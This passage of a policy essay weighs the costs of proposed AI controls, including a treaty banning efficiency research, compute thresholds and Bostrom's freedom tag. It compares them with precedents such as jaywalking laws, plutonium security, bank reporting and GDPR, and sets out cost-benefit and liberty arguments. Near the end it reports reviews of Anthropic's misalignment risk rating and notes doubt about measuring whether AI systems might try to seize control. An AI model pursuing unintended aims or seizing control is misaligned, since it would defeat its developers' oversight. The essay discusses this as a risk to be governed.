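The hardware limits would not last if researchers kept finding ways to get more from each chip. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The ban would cover work on more efficient training methods and on splitting training among scattered computers, even if scientists did it privately and never published it.

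National agencies would keep track of researchers with relevant skills, and international inspectors could interview them. Auditors could work inside organisations that did related research, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. Inspectors would monitor people because of their skills, including people who had changed jobs to comply with the ban.

This research ban would restrict ideas, whereas a rule against large data centres restricts only construction. Many of the banned ideas would have other uses. A faster way to multiply large tables of numbers would help weather forecasters as well as AI developers. Researchers who study how models work, often to make them safer, also discover ways to make them more efficient. A mathematician might not know that a result was forbidden until after finding it. Officials could publish a precise list of forbidden topics, but violators could use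 it to decide what to research. A vague list would lead cautious researchers to avoid much more than the treaty required.

There is a precedent in US law, which can treat information about nuclear weapons as restricted even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work that a journalist had written without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so an injunction may not be enough to keep information secret. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials that inspectors can control, while a training method may need only the chips that the treaty lets people keep.

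If AI does part of the research, inspectors can't learn everything by talking to scientists. A small, legal cluster could run agents that search for better training methods day and night. This problem, which METR's findings raise, has grown since the draft treaty appeared. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also acknowledged that the political will didn't exist.

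### Why thresholds fall towards ordinary machines

The pace of improvement determines how long any compute threshold remains useful. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The plausible range was wide, from five to 14 months. If a dangerous model needs C operations today and the halving time is h months, then after t months it needs

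C × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations today. If the requirement halves every eight months, it will fall to about 2.4 × 10²¹ in eight years. A single gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could then finish the training in about nine months. If the requirement halves every 14 months instead, the same card would need about 27 years, but 36 cards together could finish in about nine months, and a small criminal group could easily afford them.

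This calculation may exaggerate the danger from home computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the most important improvements save much more compute in large models than in small ones, and that efficiency has improved far more slowly for small models than researchers had assumed. Trends from the largest training runs may therefore be a poor guide to what someone can do with a few gaming cards.

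But many people won't need to train a model from scratch. They can download a capable model and modify it, which usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. They can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. The treaty has a separate limit on further training to address this, but someone with a modest amount of hardware can stay far below it.

Governments that keep lowering the threshold will eventually have to send inspectors into people's homes. If they try to stop the research that makes training cheaper instead, inspectors will have to know what scientists are working on. Governments could also accept that dangerous models will spread and prepare defences, such as better protection from cyberattacks and epidemics.

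### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the general form of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some good and some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but Bostrom thought this was mostly luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

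Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons turned out to require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. He imagines that physicists had instead discovered a way to make a bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Anybody could then destroy a city, and some people would. A powerful AI that can design epidemics might pose a similar danger if someone could train it on a gaming card.

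The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting the world economy by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom gives the default condition three features:

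- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. Countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate.
- People have diverse motives, and a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a lack of preventive policing would be fatal. Deterrence doesn't work on someone willing to die, so police would have to intervene before the attack almost every time. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9% would still miss eight. Other civilization-destroying technologies, such as a weapon that gave each country a strong incentive to attack first, would require global governance.

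### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates extreme preventive policing with the "freedom tag", which everyone wears around the neck and which has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI analyses the encrypted recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and can speak to the wearer or send the police. The software blurs intimate body parts. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways a government could use it.

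Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. For the 2019 population of 7.7 billion, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which is roughly 0.8% of world output adjusted for price differences between countries, but 1.2% at market exchange rates. He thought the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost, and it excludes the value of lost privacy.

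Bostrom did not conclude that governments should introduce freedom tags. He didn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball either, only that nobody should be confident that it doesn't. His conclusion is conditional: if the hypothesis is true, stronger preventive policing and global governance would reduce the danger, which is one reason in favour of them. To get from there to an actual recommendation, someone would have to show that

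1. the hypothesis is true
2. societies can't avoid the dangerous technology in a less intrusive way
3. surveillance would stop nearly every attack
4. the surveillance would do less harm than the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Bostrom recognised that such a system could help a tyrant stay in power. How to weigh the risk of disaster against the risk of abuse of power is a separate problem.

### Objections to the vulnerable world

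Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise researchers on existential risk for treating technological development as largely inevitable. They argue that societies can decide democratically not to build some technologies. Bostrom's urn metaphor makes this easy to overlook, because whoever draws a ball can't see its colour beforehand, whereas governments and companies often know quite a lot about what they are trying to build. Bostrom accepted that people could block particular technologies but doubted that they could do it reliably, since every country with the necessary skills would have to refrain.

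Inventions also differ from balls in an urn because one can make another less dangerous. A vaccine platform makes a new virus less threatening, and secure software leaves a hacker with fewer targets. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for deliberately speeding up defensive technologies to make the world safer without giving a central authority more power. Bostrom also favoured developing protective technologies first, but warned that some weapons might have no adequate defence. For example, nobody has found a good way to defend a city against a nuclear explosion.

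In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argued that society could collapse even without a black ball. As technologies become more complex and depend more on each other, a failure in one can spread to the rest. A worldwide surveillance system could add to that fragility, because if everyone relied on it to prevent attacks, a software fault or a hacker could remove the protection everywhere at once.

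Freedom tags would also be much better at catching bomb-makers than people training dangerous AI. A camera can show someone assembling metal and glass, but a training run just looks like a computer left on overnight. To detect it, the authorities would have to monitor the computer's activity as well as its owner.

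## How such requirements spread, and who has paid for them

Nobody has built Bostrom's freedom tag, but governments and companies have often changed public life to suit a technology or to keep one under control. Cars, plutonium, bank accounts and personal data all led to rules that also burdened people who posed little danger. These cases help show whether such requirements expand beyond their original purpose and whom they burden, but not how often they expand, because historians rarely write about safety rules that stayed limited and caused no trouble.

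### How crossing the street became an offence

In American cities around 1910, people crossed the street wherever they liked and children played in it. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) found that most judges took their side. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". In 1921 another Illinois judge struck down a city's rule requiring pedestrians to use crosswalks or cross at right angles. Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

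Many people wanted to restrict the cars. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car businesses paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by seven to one. In a 1926 survey of police chiefs, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them.

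The Cincinnati vote frightened the car industry into trying to change what people thought streets were for. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking, and at a New York safety parade a Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. The carmakers' trade association also sent newspapers blank accident forms, used the completed forms to assign blame, and sent the papers its statistics. Its spokesman, George Graham, had announced before any forms came back that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate was complaining that it had become the fashion to blame jaywalking for 70% to 90% of accidents.

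Los Angeles adopted the model law in January 1925. On downtown streets, pedestrians had to stay within crosswalks and obey signals. In return, they could stop traffic by raising a hand where there was no signal. Nobody trusted drivers to stop, so nobody used this right, and pedestrians were left with only the restrictions. A promise that websites will keep other routes open for people without tokens could fail in the same way, because it also depends on the stronger side's cooperation.

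In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton denies that a democratic majority chose this change. The historian Scott Bottles concluded that the public in Los Angeles did choose it. The Cincinnati result is some evidence for Bottles, although one side had far more money. But the children who were losing their place to play couldn't vote, and people who couldn't afford a car gave up part of the street without the benefit of driving on it.

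Jaywalking remained an offence long after the campaign that made it one. California stopped most jaywalking enforcement in 2023, 98 years after the Los Angeles law took effect, and New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024. In 2023, New York police had given more than 90% of jaywalking tickets to Black and Latino people. By the time the fines ended, engineers had spent decades building streets for fast traffic, so the roadway was still not a safe place to play.

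### The pogo stick and the robotaxi

In 2018 it seemed that self-driving cars might require pedestrians to change their behaviour again. The Verge had asked Andrew Ng, an AI researcher involved with the self-driving company Drive.ai, how the cars would deal with somebody on a pogo stick. Brooks quotes his reply in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. Ng thought many systems could handle a pogo stick on a crosswalk, but not in the middle of a highway. He said developers should work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate".

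Brooks, a roboticist, was so dismayed that he hoped the reporter had misquoted Ng. Companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and prevent deaths. Brooks replied that if governments could persuade everyone to behave well, they should do it now, without waiting for new cars, and save the 35,000 people who died on American roads each year. D Magazine reports a similar complaint from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who said that if driverless vehicles were safe only when completely separated from people, they already existed as trains.

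Ng's request was fairly modest, since bouncing along a highway was already a bad idea. But cities didn't need to retrain pedestrians or make them wear tags for robotaxis to operate. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026.

Waymo reports six crashes that injured pedestrians in 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026. It estimates that human drivers would have had 81 over the same distance in the same areas, a 93% reduction. A later Waymo analysis of 270 million miles, up to June, gives the same percentage.

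The estimate of 81 crashes for human drivers includes an adjustment for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which Waymo puts at 32% of the total. Without that adjustment, the estimate would fall to about 55, and the reduction would still be 89%. Luck could also matter because six is a small count, but even 13 crashes, the top of the usual 95% range for a count of six, would be 84% below 81.

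Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, though they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and used government-mandated crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a study of insurance claims also found substantial reductions. The paper's own comparison of crash types, which doesn't use mileage, agrees with Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections fell especially sharply. Quartz (2026) cautions that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Mapping is a form of enveloping, but Waymo pays for it and pedestrians don't have to do anything.

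The figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. California banned its cars from them on November 11, after three drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the construction incident. Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, and it suspended them all, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A few days later, the company recalled its cars for a software update because they had difficulty with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person was directing traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

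California restricted the robotaxis when they couldn't cope, whereas Los Angeles restricted pedestrians in 1925. One reason is that Waymo is a single company whose permit officials can limit overnight, while the drivers of the 1920s were a growing and well-organised part of the electorate. That reason may no longer apply if robotaxis become as common as cars were then.

Robotaxis still cause problems for other people. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Hubbard's figures show that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, taking up road space that others could use. Robotaxis also drive on streets that cities had already rebuilt for cars, with signals and marked crossings, among pedestrians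 trained since childhood to stay out of the way. Waymo's record shows that its cars don't need further restrictions on pedestrians, but we can't tell from it how they would have managed on the streets of 1910, before these changes.

This remains the clearest example of better machines making a proposed requirement unnecessary. But regulators still need crash reports to tell whether a company's record is good.

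### Plutonium and the police

When Russell Ayres wrote *Policing Plutonium* (1975), the American nuclear industry planned to extract plutonium from used fuel and put it back into reactors. Ayres worried about the policing this would require. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so a country with tonnes of it in circulation would have to watch anyone who might steal some, however much its reactors improved. Ayres expected background checks, covert surveillance, wiretaps and informers. If a theft did occur, he thought the case for "literally turning the country upside down to get it back" would be overwhelming.

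The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) used this warning in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* to separate two claims that people often confuse. The stronger claim is that a technology requires a particular political order. Winner's example was the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that it requires a strict chain of command. The weaker claim is that a technology is merely compatible with one kind of order. Supporters of solar power, for example, said it suited decentralised democracy, though solar panels work just as well under a dictatorship.

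Winner also asked whether the social order a technology requires stays inside the technical system. Sailors may have to obey a captain during a storm without their country needing a king. Plutonium would be more worrying if protecting it meant watching the public as well as the people who handled it.

The United States never tested the prediction. President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in 1977, mainly because he feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and the industry didn't revive after President Reagan lifted the ban. But Britain and France reprocessed fuel on a large scale for decades. Britain accumulated about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, enough for about 17,500 bombs by the agency's measure.

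Neither country became a police state, but Britain set up an unusual police force to protect the material. Its armed officers have powers up to 5 kilometres beyond the nuclear sites and along shipment routes. Employers vet workers at these sites. France moves plutonium by road under armed guard and keeps the details secret. These measures mostly burden workers who chose the job, though people living near a site are also subject to the special force's powers. Secrecy makes it harder for anyone to question the risk of the shipments.

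West Germany came closer to what Ayres feared. In January 1976, intelligence agents secretly entered the home of Klaus Traube, a manager at the company building a plutonium-fuelled reactor at Kalkar, and planted a microphone. They suspected him of helping terrorists and worried about what he might be able to steal. They found no evidence that he had helped terrorists, but he lost his job. *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in 1977, and the public scandal that followed limited the damage.

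Winner's stronger claim therefore fails for plutonium if it means that the technology requires an authoritarian state. The milder claim, that the technology creates pressure for surveillance, has more support but has been only partly tested. Plutonium fuel never became as common as planners expected in 1975, and no known theft has forced a government to search a whole country. Britain and France were able to confine most of the security to a few sites. Governments could do something similar for the largest AI data centres, but not for a dangerous model that fits on a home computer.

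### The $10,000 cash report

Bank rules are a better test of whether a requirement grows, because they have applied to almost everyone for half a century. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 was aimed mainly at tax evasion and organised crime. Under regulations from 1972, banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. The threshold was still $10,000 in 2024, when consumer prices were about 7.5 times as high, so the rule covered much smaller transactions in real terms. If the threshold had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $75,000.

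The Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules in 1974. Justice Lewis Powell voted to uphold them but wrote that a significant extension "would pose substantial and difficult constitutional questions". Inflation then extended the rules a little every year, so nobody had to propose an extension or defend one in court.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received 20.8 million of these cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year. It also received 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity, which can cover other kinds of transactions. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that investigators had looked at only about one in 20 of the cash reports. The GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the cash reports.

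Governments also expanded the system deliberately. Congress made money laundering a separate crime in 1986, largely to fight the drug trade. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it made fighting terrorism one of the system's main purposes and required banks to check the identity of new customers. In March 2025 the Treasury told money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 postal districts near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. Some of the businesses sued, and that September the Treasury raised the threshold to $1,000.

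Some of this growth was a reasonable response to new crimes, and a database that helps to catch tax evaders can also help to catch people who finance terrorism. But because the records are useful in this way, they rarely stay limited to their first purpose, and adding a use to a system banks have already built costs far less than building a new one. A government that made AI companies check every customer's identity would also be tempted to find new uses for the records.

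People whom banks consider risky can lose their accounts. Suppose a bank earns $300 a year from a small money-transfer business and estimates a one in 10,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $1,000 a year, so the bank does better by closing the account, even though the business is almost certainly honest. In a 2018 study, the US Government Accountability Office found that most banks along the country's south-western border had closed accounts because of concerns about money laundering.

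In 2015 a California bank that handled a large share of money transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the transfer companies' accounts. Somalia had no normal banking system, and many families relied on relatives abroad for food and school fees. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that about two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad also had difficulties with banks, such as delayed transfers. No law required the banks to drop these customers, but the penalties for accepting a bad customer were much larger than those for refusing a good one.

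Ronald Pol (2020) argued in *Anti-money laundering* that the rules achieve almost nothing. He estimated that authorities recover about $3 billion of the roughly $3 trillion in criminal proceeds generated worldwide each year, or 0.1%. Complying with the rules costs about $304 billion, roughly 100 times the amount recovered.

That ratio leaves out crimes that never happen because the proceeds would be too hard to spend. If the rules deterred crimes that would have brought in another $300 billion, about 10% of Pol's total, that amount alone would roughly match the cost of compliance. Suspicious-activity reports can also help convict someone even when no money is recovered. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday (2018) argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* that the available figures are too weak to show whether the system works. Pol's totals are also rough,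 because criminals don't report their proceeds.

The data are still too poor to say with confidence whether the rules work, even though their defenders have had 50 years and hundreds of millions of reports with which to show that they do. An AI identity scheme would have the same problem unless somebody recorded, before it started, how much fraud there was and what would count as an improvement.

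### What data protection did to small firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, was meant to protect people from surveillance. It limits what companies can do with personal data and lets people see, correct and often delete what a company holds about them. It is therefore useful evidence about rules that restrict companies for the public's benefit, such as proposed audits of AI developers.

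In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, and some may have left because they were misusing data, which would be a success. The drop in new apps is harder to dismiss because it is difficult to predict which apps will become popular, so fewer attempts will probably mean fewer good apps as well as bad ones.

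The rules also gave big companies an advantage. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies they used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the largest ones, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

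Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) found in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* that companies exposed to the GDPR lost about 8% of their profits on average. Smaller firms suffered most, while large technology companies showed no significant loss. This is partly because many compliance costs are fixed. For example, if a data-protection officer and a lawyer together cost €100,000 a year, they would take 10% of a €1 million company's revenue but 0.001% of a €10 billion company's.

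None of these studies measures the value of the privacy people gained. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that the number of consumers an online travel intermediary could observe fell by about 12.5%, which suggests that many people used their new right to refuse tracking. Someone who cares a lot about being tracked could accept all these figures and still think the GDPR was worthwhile. But the evidence does undermine the assumption that a rule aimed at powerful companies will necessarily weaken them. Certificates for agents, registries of signed crawlers and outside audits could all raise fixed costs in the same way, although a law can exempt small firms.

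### Countries without the chips

Rules for AI chips could divide countries as well as companies. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins, 2024) maps where the biggest cloud companies offered AI chips for rent and sorts countries into three groups. Countries in the Compute North have chips suitable for training advanced models, those in the Compute South mostly have older chips better suited to running finished models, and those in the Compute Desert have none. The map covers only public cloud services, so it leaves out computers that governments, universities and companies keep for themselves.

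*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a 2025 paper by the three researchers, considers the nationality of the cloud company and the chip maker as well as the data centre's location. A data centre in Kenya owned by an American company and using American chips would be under Kenyan law, but the US government could still affect what it bought and perhaps whether it kept running. The New York Times, citing the researchers' data, reported in June 2025 that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres and that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of those available to other organisations.

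Most countries would have few advanced chips even without the proposed controls, because data centres go where there is cheap electricity, capital and demand. But controls that work through chips give the most influence to governments that already have the chips or the companies that make them. A country in the Compute Desert has nothing to inspect and little to offer in a negotiation. Its researchers would rent computing power from abroad and accept whatever identity checks and limits another country had chosen.

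Those countries might still benefit from the controls. An epidemic designed with AI would also reach countries without data centres, and poor countries would probably have the fewest vaccines. But the arrangement is unfair because they could get the protection only on terms set elsewhere, and they might fall further behind in medicine, farming and education as a result. Giving them a vote on the rules or guaranteed access to computing for research would make the controls fairer without loosening the limits on dangerous training.

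### Who would pay for the AI measures

The table below applies this evidence to the proposals for AI. "Measured" means that someone has counted or tested the effect in a real system or on a benchmark. Everything else is inferred from a proposal's design, a simulation or the earlier cases. Most of the entries about freedom and power are inferred, partly because few of the proposals have been put into practice yet.

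| Measure | Who pays in money | Who loses freedom or privacy | Who gains power | What is measured and what is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for one company's agents | The company, in delays and unfinished tasks | Hardly anyone outside it | Hardly anyone | Measured: tasks lost on benchmarks with CaMeL. Inferred: the rest |
| Walled market for agents | Traders, especially small shops | Anyone with a good reason not to register | The operator of the gateway | All inferred |
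| Signed agents and separate channels | Agent operators and websites | Hobbyists who sign from a personal domain, and people who rely on agents for access | Whoever keeps the list of trusted agents | Measured: Cloudflare's share of websites. Inferred: the rest |
| Personhood credentials and anonymous tokens | Issuers, browser makers and websites | People without a suitable document, account or subscription | Issuers, and websites that choose which issuers to trust | All inferred for the new schemes |
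| Vetting users of powerful models | AI companies and their customers | Students, volunteers and people who can't safely send a passport | AI companies | All inferred; bank closures are the nearest precedent |
| Proofs that depend on a controlled environment | Owners of the site, and taxpayers who fund the research | Workers who wear tags, and people kept out | Whoever writes the specification | Measured: ARIA's £59 million budget. Inferred: the rest |
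| Location checks on chips | Chip makers and overseas data centres | Chip owners, who lose some secrecy | The US government and Nvidia | Measured: the number of chips Nvidia's tool covers. Inferred: cost per smuggled chip, from simulations |
| Meters and licences inside chips | Chip makers and buyers | Owners who need permission to keep working, including foreign hospitals and universities | The government that issues the licences | All inferred; no working prototype of a meter exists |
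| Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies | AI companies | Employees whose messages evaluators can read | Evaluators and regulators | Measured: what METR learned from access to one company. Inferred: the rest |
| Treaty limiting training and research | AI companies, researchers and people who would have used the banned advances | Researchers with relevant skills | The governments leading the coalition | All inferred |
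| Bostrom's freedom tag | Everyone, through taxes | Everyone | Whoever controls the monitoring | All inferred from a thought experiment |

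## When a constraint on people is worth its cost

Many of these burdens would fall on people who pose no danger, but that alone doesn't make the measures wrong. Preventing a large enough disaster could justify a lot of inconvenience and some loss of freedom.

### The case for acting before a disaster

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report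 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

If the risk is low because models lack ability, that protection weakens with each better model. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks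 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

As models improve, something else will have to keep the risk low. Better alignment would be the least intrusive replacement, followed by better safeguards inside the companies. But if METR's doubts are justified, nobody should count on either being ready in time. Conditions outside the model would then matter more, such as sealed networks and inspectors who can stop a training run. Still, METR's review is a reason to fix the laboratories first, and it gives little support to rules for ordinary people.

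Another argument for acting early is that modest rules now could spare people much harsher ones after a disaster. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress didn't end that programme until 2015. A federal privacy board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

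Suppose modest rules would cut the chance of an AI disaster over ten years from 10% to 7%, and that a disaster would certainly lead to harsh rules. The modest rules would then reduce the chance of harsh rules by three percentage points. Counting only the burden of the rules, the modest ones are worth having if the harsh ones would be more than about 33 times as burdensome. Bostrom's freedom tag might well be that much more burdensome than an audit.

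But modest rules can also make harsh ones easier to introduce. A government that already had a register of every AI user might be tempted to expand it even if no disaster had occurred. If that raised the chance of harsh rules by three percentage points, the benefit would disappear. The argument therefore works best for measures that a government couldn't easily turn to other uses, such as sealing off a laboratory's test network.

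### A sum with invented numbers

A simple test compares what a measure prevents with what it costs. It pays if

Δp × L > C + q × H

where Δp is the fall in the yearly probability of disaster, L is the loss from a disaster, C is the measure's yearly cost, q is the yearly probability that someone abuses it, and H is the harm that abuse would do.

Suppose a measure costs $100 billion a year and the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. Ignoring abuse, the measure breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of disaster by

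$100 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.1 percentage points

That looks easy to achieve. But suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a government uses the measure to crush its opponents, and that this would cause $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm from abuse is then $200 billion a year, twice the cost of the measure, and the break-even rises to 0.3 points.

Someone who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1% would want the measure if it removed more than 30% of the risk, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would reject the measure even if it worked perfectly. Evidence can't yet settle that disagreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months.

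The disaster is just as hard to price. Extinction would also prevent every future life, so some people would put the loss far above $100 trillion. At 1,000 times that figure, the break-even point would fall to 0.0003 points, and almost any measure would be worth its cost. But a permanent worldwide tyranny would ruin the future too. If the harm of abuse also rises a thousandfold, the break-even point goes back up to 0.2 points. At that scale the $100 billion hardly matters, and a measure is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm from disaster by more than it increases the expected harm from tyranny.

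The test also adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. A measure can pass even if all the benefits go to rich countries and all the harm falls on people who lose their bank accounts or jobs. And some people think a government shouldn't watch innocent citizens in their homes even if the gains outweigh the losses.

### An unused kill switch

The term q × H counts abuse only when it happens. Whether that is enough depends on what freedom is.

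Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) describes one kind of freedom as the absence of interference. People are free in this sense to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they might want to do. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that people are free only if nobody has the unchecked power to interfere with them. On this view, a slave with a kind master may go years without being stopped from doing anything, but is still unfree because the master could step in at any moment.

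A hospital might read its scans on chips that a foreign government can switch off but never does. By Berlin's standard the hospital has lost nothing, because every scan goes ahead, but by Pettit's it has lost a lot, because it works only as long as the government allows it to. To be safe, the director may decide not to criticise that government, or may buy equipment from its favoured companies. Anoup, the tenant who wrote to his landlord as a slave would, was legally free but in much the same position.

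Philosophers closer to Berlin's view, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that they can account for this. A switch that someone might use makes interference more likely, and that likelihood already reduces freedom. q × H roughly measures this. Pettit answers that the director could lower the likelihood by flattering the government, and it would be strange to call the hospital freer for that.

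Pettit's standard may be impossible to meet in full. Thomas Simpson (2017) objected in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a large enough group of citizens could always overpower anyone, so nobody would ever be free. Treating unchecked power as a matter of degree seems more useful, since a switch that needs a court order leaves the hospital less exposed than one an official can press alone.

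A government that sincerely promised never to use the switch would satisfy Berlin's concern about interference but do almost nothing about Pettit's concern, unchecked power. Exempting hospitals, limiting shutdowns to a few hours, and paying for the damage also mainly reduce interference. To reduce unchecked power, the law would have to make the grounds for a shutdown public, require several independent bodies to agree, and let owners challenge the decision before it takes effect, since a hearing three weeks later would be almost useless to the hospital.

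Pettit's idea can also be an argument for constraints. A company that can expose millions of strangers to a catastrophe without asking anyone has unchecked power over them. People who care about this kind of freedom therefore have reason to want both inspectors in AI laboratories and checks on those inspectors.

### Adapting instead of restricting

Some researchers would put more effort into adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. The paper gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its systems. The company can make it harder to find out who works there, train staff to spot such emails, and require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can also plant false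 documents to make whatever the criminal steals less useful.

Adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper to train and restrictions have to reach more developers. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had by 2024 trained 56 models using more compute than GPT-3. Restrictions can also block good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses prevents terrorists from using the model to make one, but also prevents scientists from using it to fight one.

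Adaptation can still burden the public. Bernardi and colleagues point to Britain, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths. But Los Angeles was also adapting to cars when it restricted how people crossed the street. To protect elections, Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures including "verifying humanity on social media", which could mean requiring a personhood credential. They offer this only as an illustration, but an adaptation measure can still harm privacy.

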